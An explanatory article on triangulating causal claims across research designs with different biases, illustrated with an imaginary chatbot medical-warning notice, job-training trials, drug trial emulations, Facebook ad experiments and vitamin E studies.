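# Combining research designs with different weaknesses to test a causal claim

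## Three research designs and the idea of combining them

In causal research, triangulation means answering one question with several study designs whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated. Epidemiologists, who study what causes disease in populations, gave the practice its present definition in the 2010s, though psychologists and sociologists had used the word long before. Any single design can give a wrong answer, but different designs tend to go wrong for different reasons, so when their results agree, error is a less likely explanation.

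Take a plain question: does a warning message in a chatbot reduce harm? Suppose a company runs a chatbot that sometimes gives wrong answers to medical questions. The company writes a short notice, to appear beside every medical answer, telling the user to check with a pharmacist or doctor. The harm at issue is a user acting on wrong medical advice, and the company estimates how often that happens by surveying users after four weeks. (The company is imaginary, and so are its figures below.)

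One option is a *randomised experiment*, in which chance decides who or what receives the intervention. The company's software flips a coin for each account and shows the notice if the coin comes up heads. The analyst then compares the two groups' survey answers. The coin flip is unrelated to anything about the users, so the groups should be alike on average in age, health and caution, and also in things nobody measured.

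A *natural experiment* uses an outside event, rule or staggered rollout that assigned the intervention almost arbitrarily. Suppose the Danish translation of the notice was ready in March and the Norwegian one in June. Because of a translator's schedule, Danish users saw the notice for three months while Norwegian users did not. An analyst can compare how the rate of harm changed in Denmark that spring with how it changed in Norway.

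If the notice is instead an optional setting, the company can do a *controlled observational study*. This design compares units (here, users) that did and did not receive the intervention, by their own or others' choice, and adjusts for measured differences between them. The analyst compares users who switched the notice on with users of similar age, education and health who left it off.

### From a difference to an effect

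Each of these studies yields a number, the difference in the rate of harm with and without the notice. Whether that number is the effect of the notice is a further question. Hammerton and Munafò (2021), in *Causal inference with observational data*, start from what a causal effect is: the difference between what would happen to a person with the exposure and what would happen to the same person without it. Nobody ever observes both. Every study has to fill in the missing half from other people, or from the same people at another time, and the answer is only as good as the substitute. One can write any study's result as a sum:

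$$\text{estimate} = \text{true effect} + \text{bias} + \text{random error}$$

Random error comes from the luck of which users land in which group, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose 10% of users come to harm without the notice and 8% with it, so the true effect is 2 percentage points. With 500 users in each group, the typical random error in the estimated difference (its standard error) is about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the effect itself. With 50,000 in each group, it is about 0.18 points.

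*Bias* is error that stays in an estimate however large the sample is. If users who saw the notice feel foolish admitting that they ignored it, they will under-report harm in the survey, and the notice will look better than it is. Surveying a million of them would make the estimate very precise but would not remove this error.

When people choose for themselves whether to receive an intervention, the most troublesome bias is usually *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both who receives the intervention and the outcome. Suppose that the notice in the optional setting does nothing, and that cautious users act on wrong advice 4% of the time and everyone else 12% of the time. Cautious users make up 70% of those who switch the notice on and 25% of those who leave it off. The rate of harm is then 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 12% = 6.4% among users with the notice, and 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 12% = 10%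 among users without it. The useless notice appears to prevent 3.6 cases of harm per hundred users. If the company had a good measure of caution, the analyst could compare equally cautious users with and without the notice and find no difference. If it has only age and education, which are loosely related to caution, adjusting for them will probably remove only part of the 3.6-point difference.

In real cases, several biases can operate at once. People who drink no alcohol do worse on a range of outcomes than people who drink a little, and Hammerton and Munafò list ways this could happen even if alcohol protects no one. The groups may differ in social and economic position. Some abstainers gave up drinking because they were already ill. Healthier drinkers may also be more likely to volunteer for research.

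An *identifying assumption* is a condition that must hold for a design's estimate to equal the causal effect it is meant to measure. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, list these assumptions for each design. A randomised experiment requires that the groups be similar except for the intervention. A natural experiment requires the same of the populations that the event or rule divided, which is a stronger assumption without random assignment. In a controlled observational study, the analyst must have measured all the confounders accurately and adjusted for them. For the Danish and Norwegian users, the condition is that harm would have changed by the same amount in both countries had neither seen the notice. A Danish newspaper scandal in April about chatbots and drug doses would violate this condition. The data can make such a condition more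 or less plausible but cannot establish whether it holds, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise.

Before doing any of this, researchers have to specify the *target effect*, which means stating the cause, the outcome, the population, and the time period. "Does a warning reduce harm?" is not specific enough. The coin-flip experiment estimates the effect of showing the notice to all users over four weeks. The optional setting bears most directly on people who want a warning, and they may respond to it differently. After a year, many users may have stopped reading the notice, so a study of that period could find a smaller effect even if neither result is biased.

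Even a very ambitious trial covers only part of what people want to know. *Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) discusses the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, which ended before completion. Even if completed, the trial could not have estimated effects for people under 50, detected effects on most cancers, or shown what happens beyond its planned ten-year follow-up.

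### Three things called replication

When a finding looks doubtful, the usual advice is to replicate it. "Replication" can mean at least three activities, which guard against different errors.

The narrowest approach is to run the same study again as exactly as possible. Another team uses the company's software, wording and survey, recruits the same kind of user and flips the coins again. If the original result was luck, the rerun will probably show that. In *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, the psychologist David Lykken (1968) distinguished two versions of this. Literal replication duplicates everything, and the closest anyone can get is to ask the original investigator to run more subjects. Operational replication follows only the recipe in the published methods, so it tests whether the investigator listed the conditions that matter. Lykken's example is Clever Hans,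 a horse that seemed able to add. The performance depended on the trainer standing where the horse could see him. The replication failed because the recipe didn't mention the trainer and he was left out.

A researcher can also repeat the design elsewhere, for example at a second company in another country that makes the same notice optional and compares its users in the same way. If the result holds up, it was not peculiar to the first company. But cautious people probably like warnings in both countries, so the second study does little to rule out confounding unless the researcher picked that country because choices there follow a different pattern. *Repetition* means running the same design again, whether at the same site or a new one.

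Testing the claim with another design is a different activity. After finding its 3.6 points among users who chose the notice, the company would run the coin-flip experiment or look at what happened between the two translation dates. Users' caution is a poor explanation for a difference between groups assigned by coin flip. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* places all three activities on a continuum from replication through generalization to triangulation. Its example of triangulation pairs a mouse study using an injected drug with a human study in which people take the drug by mouth.

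Lykken had another category, constructive replication, which does not quite fit on that continuum. Here the replicator gets only a clear statement of the claimed fact and devises new methods of sampling, measurement and analysis. Lykken developed the idea using a paper by the psychologist Sapolsky, who had proposed that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe in conception through the mouth, and that such patients should both see frogs in Rorschach inkblots and have eating disorders. In one hospital, 19 of 31 patients who saw frogs had eating disorders in their charts, compared with 5 of 31 who did not see frogs. Lykken asked 20 colleagues, mostly clinicians, how probable the theory was. Their median answer was 0.01 both before and after they heard the result.

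The colleagues found it easy to believe that something else caused the association. Squeamish people, for instance, might tend both to see frogs and to have trouble eating. Lykken doubted that even the association would hold up, because at his own hospital he would have had to search several thousand records to find 31 patients who saw frogs. If a constructive replication had succeeded with a new hospital, a new way of choosing patients, and direct measurement of food intake in place of nurses' notes, it would have been much better evidence that the association was real, but squeamishness would have explained the association as well as before. So varying the methods tests a causal claim only if some of the variation removes a rival cause.

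### What counts as triangulation

Lawlor and colleagues include that condition in the definition of triangulation that later epidemiologists quote. They define it as strengthening causal conclusions by combining results from several approaches, each with "different (and assumed to be largely unrelated) key sources of potential bias". By a source they mean the process that produces the bias, not its textbook name. For example, confounding can affect both an observational study and a randomised experiment. In the observational study it usually comes from something unmeasured or badly measured, whereas in the experiment it comes from people tampering with the allocation or from analysts who don't compare the groups as randomised. There is no obvious reason for those processes to produce the same wrong estimate. That two biases are unrelated is still an assumption, which researchers must judge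 from how each study worked because the results can't show it.

This makes triangulation different from meta-analysis, the standard way of pooling studies into one average. Lawlor and colleagues describe meta-analysis as combining results from the same design on the assumption that all of them are unbiased and estimate the same effect. Averaging reduces random error but not an error that every study shares. Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024) point out in *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* that pooling doesn't remove consistent bias inherent to the method. Ten companies with optional notices and the same mix of cautious users would each find about 3.6 points, and their average would be 3.6 points with a narrow margin of error that didn't reflect the shared bias. The two practices do overlap somewhat. Gutierrez and colleagues recommend sorting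 the studies in a meta-analysis by their key weakness, so that readers can see whether the answer changes when the assumption changes.

Triangulation itself needs large samples. In *Triangulation in biomedical research* (2025), Wolters points out that the more random error there is, the larger a bias must be before it produces a detectable difference between two results. An experiment with 500 users in each group would be compatible with both the observational study's 3.6 points and no effect, so its agreement with that study would be very weak evidence for the effect.

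Lawlor and colleagues also exclude from triangulation the practice of analysing one dataset with several methods of adjusting for measured differences, such as regression, stratification, propensity scores (which summarise each person's estimated chance of receiving the intervention) or various kinds of weighting. These methods rest on different statistical assumptions, and they often agree. But if the company never measured caution, none of them can adjust for it, and all of them will give similarly inflated estimates. Lawlor and colleagues consider it clearly wrong to treat the shared answer as probably correct, since it is likely to be confounded. They do think the exercise is useful for checking that a result does not depend on one modelling choice.

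They allow several approaches within a single cohort if the main sources of bias differ, so sharing a dataset is not itself the objection. However, the boundary is a little unclear. They list difference in differences, which compares changes over time between groups, among the methods that do not count as triangulation when applied to the same data. But an analyst would use that calculation for Denmark and Norway, and they list natural experiments among the approaches that do count. The most sensible reading is probably that the formula matters less than why some people received the intervention and others did not. A design that relies on a translator's schedule therefore differs from one that relies on a user's preference, even if both use the same formula.

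### Where the idea came from

The word "triangulation" comes from surveying. Since at least the 1600s, surveyors have used triangles to calculate distances they could not easily measure from ones they could. Some critics object that the research usage has nothing to do with this. Lawlor and colleagues reply that researchers also cannot measure an unbiased causal effect directly, and so approach it from several positions. But two imperfect studies do not fix the size of an effect the way two accurate sightlines fix a point, so Treur and colleagues describe the aim as better evidence on the effect's direction and nature rather than a precise estimate.

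Psychologists brought the idea into research as a problem of measurement. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked when a personality or ability test measures what it is supposed to measure. They defined reliability as agreement between two maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between two maximally different ones. Because methods can be more or less independent, they treated reliability and validity as regions on one continuum. They also quoted the philosopher Herbert Feigl, who had written a year earlier of fixing scientific concepts by "triangulation in logical space". Webb and colleagues (1966), in *Unobtrusive Measures*, applied this reasoning to social scientists who relied only on interviews and questionnaires, advising them to use several measures that share the component of interest but differ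 in their irrelevant components. In his paper two years later, Lykken compared a study that replicates operationally but not constructively to a test that is reliable but not valid.

For sociologists, the main text was Norman Denzin's *The Research Act* (1970), in which he argued that no single method, theory or observer captures everything relevant about a situation. Triangulation in his sense could therefore mean combining data sources, investigators or theories as well as methods. According to *Varianten der Triangulation* (Schreier, Echterhoff and colleagues, 2023), combining methods became the usual meaning in empirical social research. Sociologists often combined interviews with statistics to see more aspects of a subject. Epidemiologists have a narrower purpose, since they want methods that fail in different ways.

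In a 2018 comment in *Nature*, Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith made the case for combining research designs to a general scientific audience. Researchers in many fields were then worried about published findings that other laboratories could not reproduce, and much of the proposed remedy was more replication. Munafò and Davey Smith argued that replication is not enough, because faithful repeats of a study with a biased design will keep producing the biased answer. As agreeing results accumulate, that answer will look better established than it is.

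The term "triangulation" has since spread, but without a single agreed meaning. Treur and colleagues counted 1,294 publications since 2005 that mention or facilitate triangulation in mental health and substance-use research alone. They found that researchers use the term for combining designs with different biases, but also for applying several statistical methods, using one method in several samples, or measuring one variable in several ways. A paper that reports triangulated evidence may therefore have compared designs with different biases, or it may have run several regressions on the same survey.

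## How each design goes wrong, and by how much

To judge whether two designs have different biases, a researcher has to know how each one usually fails. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, suggest starting by imagining an ideal trial of the question, in which the sample is unlimited and representative, everyone follows the instructions, nobody drops out, and every measurement is correct. The researcher then checks where each part of the real study (who took part, who received what, how long follow-up lasted, how the team measured the outcome) departs from that ideal. They wrote the method for observational studies, but real randomised experiments also depart from the ideal.

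### Randomised experiments

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. They must then stay alike in everything except the intervention, and most problems arise when they don't.

Dropout is a common example. Suppose the chatbot company's notice does nothing, and 10% of users come to harm with or without it. Among users without the notice, 80% answer the four-week survey. Among users with it, 80% of the unharmed answer but only 60% of the harmed, because some are embarrassed at having ignored a warning. The survey then shows 10% harm in one group and about 7.7% in the other, so the useless notice seems to prevent 2.3 cases per hundred users. The usual check is to compare response rates, here 80% and 78%. With 50,000 users in each group, that gap would be too large to put down to chance. With 500, it could easily be chance, and the company would probably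 miss an error larger than the 2-point effect it hopes to find. Lawlor and colleagues mention that people leave trials because of side effects or a sense that the treatment isn't helping. If such people leave mainly from the treated group, the remaining results make the intervention look better than it is.

Non-compliance means people do not get what the coin flip assigned them. Suppose a quarter of the users assigned the notice have an old version of the app that can't display it. If the notice lowers harm by 2 points among those who see it, the difference between the whole groups will be 1.5 points. That is a fair estimate of the effect of assigning the notice, but it understates the effect of seeing it. Moving the old-version users into the other group would be a mistake, since people who never update their apps probably differ in other ways too. Keeping the original groups and dividing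 1.5 by 0.75, the share who saw the notice, is safer and gives the 2 points again. The company can work out the size of this correction by logging which users' screens displayed the notice.

Spillover happens when the intervention affects the comparison group. If that group shares the benefit, the study underestimates the effect. Suppose 40% of the users without the notice live with someone who has it, and hearing about it second-hand gives them half the benefit. Harm among users without the notice falls from 10% to 9.6%, and the estimated effect shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.6. Spillover can also lead to an overestimate when the groups compete, as when graduates of a training scheme take jobs that people in the comparison group would otherwise have got. An experimenter can look for spillover by randomising by household instead of by user and seeing whether the estimate changes.

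Blinding is harder when people can see the intervention. Participants who know their group may answer survey questions differently, and staff who know it may record results differently, usually in favour of the intervention. The company could show the other group a dummy notice of the same size about something harmless, or count harm from pharmacy records instead of asking users. Lack of blinding is common even in medicine. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded 80 trials of drugs, surgery and devices for risk of bias. They rated 45 at low risk and had some concerns about 34, mainly because patients or the people assessing outcomes knew which treatment was given.

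A short trial, or one with unusual participants, can be free of bias and still miss the target effect. The National Supported Work programme, a US job-training scheme of the 1970s for people with very poor employment prospects, included a randomised trial. In one sample of its male participants, training raised yearly earnings by $886. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports an effect of $1,794 in a subsample that had been out of work more. Both samples contain only a few hundred men, so chance may explain part of the gap. But the programme's operators also reported large benefits for women and almost none for young participants, so the effect depended a good deal on who was trained. Comparing the participants with the population of interest can show whether they are unusual, and following them for longer can show whether the effect lasts.

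### Natural experiments

*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require the event behind a natural experiment to divide people at random. The analyst therefore needs an argument for what would have happened to the exposed group without the event, and each of the three most common methods relies on a different one.

*Difference-in-differences* compares changes. Suppose the rate of harm in Denmark falls from 11% to 8.5% after the notice arrives, while in Norway, still without it, the rate falls from 10% to 9.5%:

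$$\text{estimate} = (8.5 - 11) - (9.5 - 10) = -2 \text{ points}$$

Any lasting difference between Danes and Norwegians cancels out, as does any change that affects both equally. But the estimate is right only if the two trends would have been parallel without the notice. If Danish harm was already falling by half a point more per quarter than Norwegian harm, 25% of the estimated effect comes from the old trend. The standard check is to run the same calculation on quarters before the notice, when the result should be zero.

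That check can't detect a new event that coincides with the intervention. The Danish newspaper scandal would make the notice look more effective than it is, and so might a revised Danish survey that went out with the notice and defined harm more narrowly. To check for the scandal's effect, the company could look at Danish users of a rival chatbot that has no notice. If harm fell among them too, the notice probably didn't cause all of the drop among the company's own users.

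The reason for the timing also matters. Timing set by a translator's schedule is harmless, but suppose the company translated the notice into Danish first because Danish complaints had just spiked. A spike tends to subside by itself, and that decline would be counted as an effect of the notice. Labour economists call the same pattern in job training the Ashenfelter dip. People often enrol after an unusually bad year, so their earnings would have recovered somewhat anyway.

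*Regression discontinuity* uses a rule with a cut-off. Suppose the company shows the notice only to users aged 65 and over. People just under and just over 65 should be nearly alike, so the analyst fits the trend in harm by age on each side and takes the gap between the two lines at 65 as the effect. This assumes that harm would otherwise change smoothly with age. The assumption fails if something else starts at 65, such as free prescriptions, which might reduce harm by sending people to a pharmacist. It also fails if users enter false birth dates to get or avoid the notice. The analyst can check for an unusual number of users just to one side of the cut-off, a jump in something the notice can't change (such as education), or apparent effects at ages where no rule applies. Even a sound estimate is for people of about 65 and may not apply to people of 30.

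An *instrumental variable* is something that changes who receives the intervention but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose the notice is an optional setting and the company emails users about it, but a server fault leaves an arbitrary half of the list without the email. Of those who got it, 30% switch the notice on, against 20% of the rest, and their rate of harm is 0.2 points lower. If the email worked only by getting people to switch the notice on, the extra tenth of users who did so account for the whole reduction:

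$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{difference in harm}}{\text{difference in use}} = \frac{0.2}{0.30 - 0.20} = 2 \text{ points}$$

This is the same division that corrected for non-compliance above, with the coin flip as the instrument.

Lawlor and colleagues list three conditions for the method. The instrument must be associated with the exposure, be unrelated to confounders, and affect the outcome only through the exposure. Violations of the last condition can cause large errors because the division magnifies them. If the email also told people to be careful with medical answers, and this alone lowered harm by 0.1 points, the estimate would be 3 points when the truth was 2. One check is to look at users whose old app has no such setting. The email can't make them switch anything on, so lower harm among those who received it would show that it affects harm in another way. An instrument that barely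 changes the exposure biases the estimate towards the ordinary confounded comparison in a single-sample analysis, and towards zero when exposure and outcome data come from two separate samples.

The 2-point effect also applies only to users who switched the notice on because of the email, assuming the email didn't cause anyone to switch it off. Users who would have switched it on anyway, or who never would, don't contribute to the estimate. An instrumental-variable study and an experiment on all users can therefore give different estimates even if neither is biased.

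Even data from a lottery can need adjustment. Imbens and Xu re-analysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players from the mid-1980s, which economists had used to study how prize money affects work. Players who won different amounts already differed before the draw, probably because some had bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. The data included earnings for the six years before each player won, which Imbens and Xu could use to test their adjusted estimates because the prize could not have affected them. The tests came out well, which they take as strong support for the estimates.

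### Controlled observational studies

With no coin flip and no outside event, everything depends on the adjustment. Economists call the identifying assumption unconfoundedness. Let $W$ stand for whether a person received the intervention, $X$ for the person's measured characteristics, and $Y(0)$ for the outcome that person would have had without it. The assumption is

$$W \perp Y(0) \mid X$$

Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same measured characteristics, knowing who received the intervention gives no information about how they would have fared without it. The analyst also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of person who received the intervention has a counterpart who didn't. The analyst can use the data to confirm overlap, but not unconfoundedness.

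The direction of the bias from unmeasured confounding depends on who tends to receive the intervention. Warnings look more effective than they are because cautious people choose to receive them, while job-training schemes look less effective than they are because they enrol people with poor prospects. Someone who knows how people came to receive an intervention can often predict the direction of the bias, but rarely its size.

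Measuring a confounder badly can be nearly as harmful as not measuring it. In the earlier example of the optional notice, caution alone produced a 3.6-point difference in harm. Suppose the company uses a questionnaire that correctly classifies users as cautious or incautious 80% of the time. Among users it labels cautious, those with the notice still have 2.7 points less harm than those without, because more of them really are cautious. Among users it labels incautious, the gap is 2.3 points. Weighting the two gaps by the share of notice users in each group gives about 2.5 points, so adjusting for the questionnaire's labels removes less than a third of the bias. The company could detect this problem with a small validation study comparing the questionnaire with a better measure.

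Reverse causation would push the notice's apparent effect the other way. A user who acted on wrong advice last week may switch the notice on as a result, and a survey that measures both at once will make the notice look harmful. Recording which came first helps a lot, unless the harm began unnoticed before the first record.

Selection covers how people get into an analysis or drop out of it. Suppose the analyst counts as notice users only those who kept the setting on for four weeks. Anyone who came to harm in the first week and deleted the app is excluded, so the group loses some of its failures before the comparison starts. Epidemiologists call one version of this immortal time bias, because patients have to survive long enough to enter the treated group. Wang and colleagues cite a review that found it in 57% of observational studies. They also describe a Swedish registry study that copied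 the design of IDEAL, a trial of early against late dialysis, and found mortality ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial. More traditional analyses that allowed this kind of bias reversed the association. An analyst can check for the problem by writing down when follow-up starts and asking whether anything that happened later decided who belongs to which group.

Real studies usually have several of these problems at once. Wijesuriya and colleagues examine whether any breastfeeding in the first year lowers the risk of asthma at age six, using a cohort of 5,279 infants in Melbourne. The investigators had no data on high blood pressure in pregnancy, which may affect both breastfeeding and asthma. Families who consented were more likely to have a child with a history of eczema, and breastfeeding may affect those children differently. Many families left before the later follow-ups,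 and how readily they sought healthcare may have influenced both who stayed and who got an asthma diagnosis. Parents reported both the breastfeeding and the asthma. Analysts commonly test how sensitive a result is to one bias at a time, which Wijesuriya and colleagues consider misleading because the biases may depend on each other and may shift the result in different directions.

A *negative control* can expose some of this. The analyst repeats the study on a relationship that can't be causal but should have the same biases, by changing either the outcome or the exposure. The medical notice can't prevent bicycle accidents, so if its users also have fewer of those, they are probably more cautious people. Similarly, two-step login doesn't protect anyone from wrong drug doses, so if users who turn it on report 3 points less medical harm, caution probably explains most of the notice's 3.6 points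 too. The method only works if the real and control comparisons have the same confounders. If two-step login appeals to technically minded users more than to cautious ones, finding no difference in medical harm would be falsely reassuring. Economists often use the same outcome, measured before the intervention began, and call this a placebo test.

### Job training and the first large errors

When a randomised trial exists, researchers can measure how far a non-randomised estimate is from the trial's estimate. In a within-study comparison, they keep the trial's treated group but replace its randomised comparison group with a non-randomised one. The difference between the two estimates is the bias of the non-randomised estimate plus the random error in both.

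The best-known example is a 1986 paper by the economist Robert LaLonde, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. He first compared 297 men who had received training in the National Supported Work trial with the trial's 425 controls. He then replaced the controls with men from two national datasets, 2,490 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and 15,922 from the Current Population Survey (CPS). The table gives some of his estimates of the effect on 1978 earnings, taken from his original tables, which Imbens and Xu reprint.

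| Comparison group | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference-in-differences, 1975–78 | Adjusted for all measured variables, including earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial controls | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| CPS | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly affects the estimates made with the trial's controls, but with the survey samples it determines whether training appears to raise earnings or sharply reduce them. The PSID men had earned about $19,000 in 1975 and the trial's participants about $3,000, and no simple regression could adjust for that difference. LaLonde also tried smaller comparison groups that looked more like the participants, but those estimates varied too. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in choosing among the estimates.

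Difference-in-differences comes closest to the trial estimate for the men, but it did badly for the women in the same programme. It put the effect for women at $3,097 with the PSID and $3,578 with the CPS, while the trial estimate was $833. Allowing for a temporary dip in earnings before enrolment reduced these figures to $1,746 and $1,214, so the dip plausibly explains part of the error. This wasn't a natural experiment, because participants weren't separated from the survey samples by anything arbitrary.

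LaLonde's placebo test is probably the most useful result for someone without a trial. In 1975, before any training, the men already earned $15,997 less than the PSID sample. An analyst who ran that check would have known not to believe the −$15,578 estimate.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results. They restricted the data to men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, discarded survey members who didn't resemble the participants, and used propensity scores to compare the rest with the participants. Their estimates were close to the trial's $1,794 for that subsample. Imbens and Xu repeated the comparison with a range of newer estimators. With the CPS men, several estimates were near $1,794, and after trimming for overlap they all agreed fairly well with one another and with the trial. With the PSID men, the untrimmed estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. The trimmed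 estimates were all negative, while the trial estimate for the corresponding men was $306, though the standard errors were too large to rule out chance.

The placebo test makes the CPS result less reassuring. Imbens and Xu estimated the "effect" of training on 1975 earnings, and every non-randomised estimator gave a large negative estimate, even after trimming. In LaLonde's original male sample, most modern estimates of the training effect were also negative. Imbens and Xu regard the pairing of Dehejia and Wahba's subsample with the CPS as an outlier and warn that it may have given researchers false confidence.

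### Eight observational designs

One programme can't show what usually happens. In *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021) combined 39 within-study comparisons, 24 of them about academic achievement. They classified each non-randomised estimate by whether it had a pretest (the outcome measured before the intervention), a local comparison group (for schools, one from the same district), and a relatively rich set of other variables, covering at least four areas such as demographics or education. The possible combinations of these three features give eight designs. The table shows five of them. Errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, averaged within each study for each type of outcome.

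| Elements in the design | Estimates | Mean error | Standard deviation of errors | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | −0.34 | 0.55 | −2.10 to 0.19 |
| Rich variables only | 8 | 0.17 | 0.61 | −0.36 to 1.58 |
| Local group only | 19 | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.62 to 0.36 |
| Pretest only | 26 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.29 to 0.33 |
| All three | 17 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.12 to 0.09 |

The spread of the errors matters more than their mean, because studies with only a pretest have no error on average, but any single one could easily be off by 0.15 in either direction. Studies with only rich variables did poorly, though that row has only eight estimates.

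Zurovac and colleagues treat an error below 0.10 standard deviations as tolerable, a limit that in education equals the difference between the median student and one at the 54th percentile. Under their less cautious model, the best design has an estimated 99% chance of staying within that limit the next time it is used. The estimate falls to 69% under their more cautious model, which also allows errors to vary within a study and borrows information across designs. The limit is generous for small effects, since an intervention that truly raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations could look nearly useless or nearly twice as effective as it is.

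The 39 comparisons also drew on only 25 trials' data, and different studies fill different rows of the table, so some of the differences between designs may reflect differences between subjects. To address this mismatch between rows, a largely separate team ran six comparisons that each included all eight designs. According to Zurovac and colleagues, the ranking mostly held up, and the chance of a tolerable error in the best design was at least 90% under both models. Natural experiments have had fewer such tests, with related meta-analyses covering 15 comparisons for regression discontinuity and 12 for a design that compares interrupted time series.

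### Drug studies that copy a trial

In a target trial emulation, medical researchers design an observational study to imitate a particular trial. They reproduce the trial's protocol (who is eligible, which treatments are compared, when follow-up starts and which outcome is measured) as closely as possible using existing health records. The RCT-DUPLICATE consortium did this for 32 drug trials and published its results in 2023. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the consortium chose trials that mattered to drug regulators and seemed feasible to copy in three US insurance databases. A trial counted as feasible if the databases recorded its treatments, main outcome and eligibility criteria.

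The correlation between the trials' results and the emulations' was 0.82. It was 0.93 in the 16 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design most closely, though the consortium made that split after the fact. A high correlation doesn't show that the effects were the same size, because it would have been perfect even if every emulation had doubled the trial's effect on the scale of the analysis. The consortium also chose trials that could be emulated with insurance records, so these figures come from favourable conditions.

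In May 2026, Wang and colleagues analyzed a wider set of 106 emulation-trial pairs from 49 publications. The correlation dropped to 0.58 overall but was 0.83 in the 62 closer emulations. They also divided each emulation's effect ratio by the trial's, so 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.03), but 17% of pairs fell outside a range of 0.70 to 1.43, so a single emulation can differ substantially from its trial even when the average is close. The emulation and the trial matched on statistical significance in only half the pairs. An older literature on less carefully matched drug studies also shows close agreement on average but large individual differences. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 reviews, reports a median ratio of 0.92 between observational and trial results, yet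 43.2% of the differences counted as extreme.

Some of these gaps arise because the emulation and the trial estimated different effects. Two emulations used records from US veterans, and 98.8% of their patients were men, compared with 66% in the trials. Another measured deaths at 25 days, while the trial measured them at 30. A re-analysis of 29 RCT-DUPLICATE pairs by Heyard and colleagues, summarised by Wang and colleagues, found that three features explained much of the disagreement. Some treatments had started in hospital, where insurance claims don't record them. Some trials had made patients stop a previous drug at randomisation, which is unusual in ordinary care. Some drugs took longer to work than many patients outside a trial keep taking them.

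Hindsight may also have influenced the emulations in the 2026 review. Every emulation came after its trial, so the analysts could have known the answer, and only 35% of the publications had a publicly registered protocol. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 comparisons in which the observational research appeared before the trials. That observational research overstated benefits for mortality, with a ratio of 1.31. It wasn't designed to emulate trials, so the overstatement may be due to its design rather than to the analysts not knowing the answer. Registering emulations of trials that are still running would separate the two explanations.

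### Facebook advertising

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) is far larger than any study above. It analysed 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment had about 7.3 million users, so random error was small in most of them. Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see the ad, or a control group, who couldn't. Only about 77% of the test group saw it, so the researchers used assignment as an instrument for exposure, as in the non-compliance example above.

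The researchers then discarded the control group and compared users in the test group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't, as an advertiser would have to do after an ordinary campaign. They could adjust for over 5,000 characteristics of each user, including Facebook's predictions of who would respond. They tried propensity score matching and a newer technique, double machine learning, which predicts who sees the ad and who buys, then estimates the ad's effect from the variation those predictions leave unexplained.

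Lift is the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of some action among people who saw it. The median lift in the experiments was 29% for early steps such as viewing a page, 18% for middle steps such as putting an item in a basket, and 5% for late steps such as buying. For the same steps, double machine learning gave medians of 83%, 58% and 24%, and matching gave 173%, 176% and 64%. Double machine learning, the better of the two methods, still overstated the typical effect on late steps nearly fivefold. An advertiser who relied on its estimate and needed a 10% lift to break even would have kept paying for a campaign that lost money.

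The sample covers advertisers who chose to experiment, and others may differ. Moakler worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which supplies the experimentation tool that the results favour. Still, an outside advertiser with far less data would probably not do better. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. An automated auction decides which ad a user sees, using details of that moment. The platform doesn't normally keep those details, and storing them for billions of auctions would be very expensive.

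Adjustment probably did so much worse here than in the better drug studies because of how people come to receive the intervention. Most of the drug pairs compared a drug with another active drug, so both groups were patients whom a doctor had decided to treat. Facebook's auction favours users who seem likely to respond, and an analyst has to adjust for that likelihood without having seen everything the auction used to estimate it.

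## Why a second design usually adds more than a second site

People also decide for themselves whether to take vitamins. In the 1980s researchers asked two large groups of Americans about their diets and supplements, and then counted cases of coronary heart disease. Among about 87,000 female nurses followed for eight years, those with the highest vitamin E intake had 0.66 times the risk of those with the lowest (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.87), according to *Plasma and Dietary Antioxidant Status as Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors*. *Vitamin E consumption and the risk of coronary heart disease in men* (1993) reports that, among 39,910 male health professionals, those with a high intake had a relative risk of 0.64 (0.49 to 0.83) after adjustment for age and several coronary risk factors.

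The second study used participants of the other sex and found almost the same result. Pooling the two in the usual way gives a relative risk of about 0.65, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.79. There was also a plausible mechanism, because oxidised cholesterol particles lodge more easily in artery walls and vitamin E is an antioxidant. The investigators in the men's study warned that their data could not prove causation and that public advice should wait for more studies. But according to *Randomized trials of vitamin E* (2004), about one in four US adults was taking vitamin E supplements before any randomised evidence was available.

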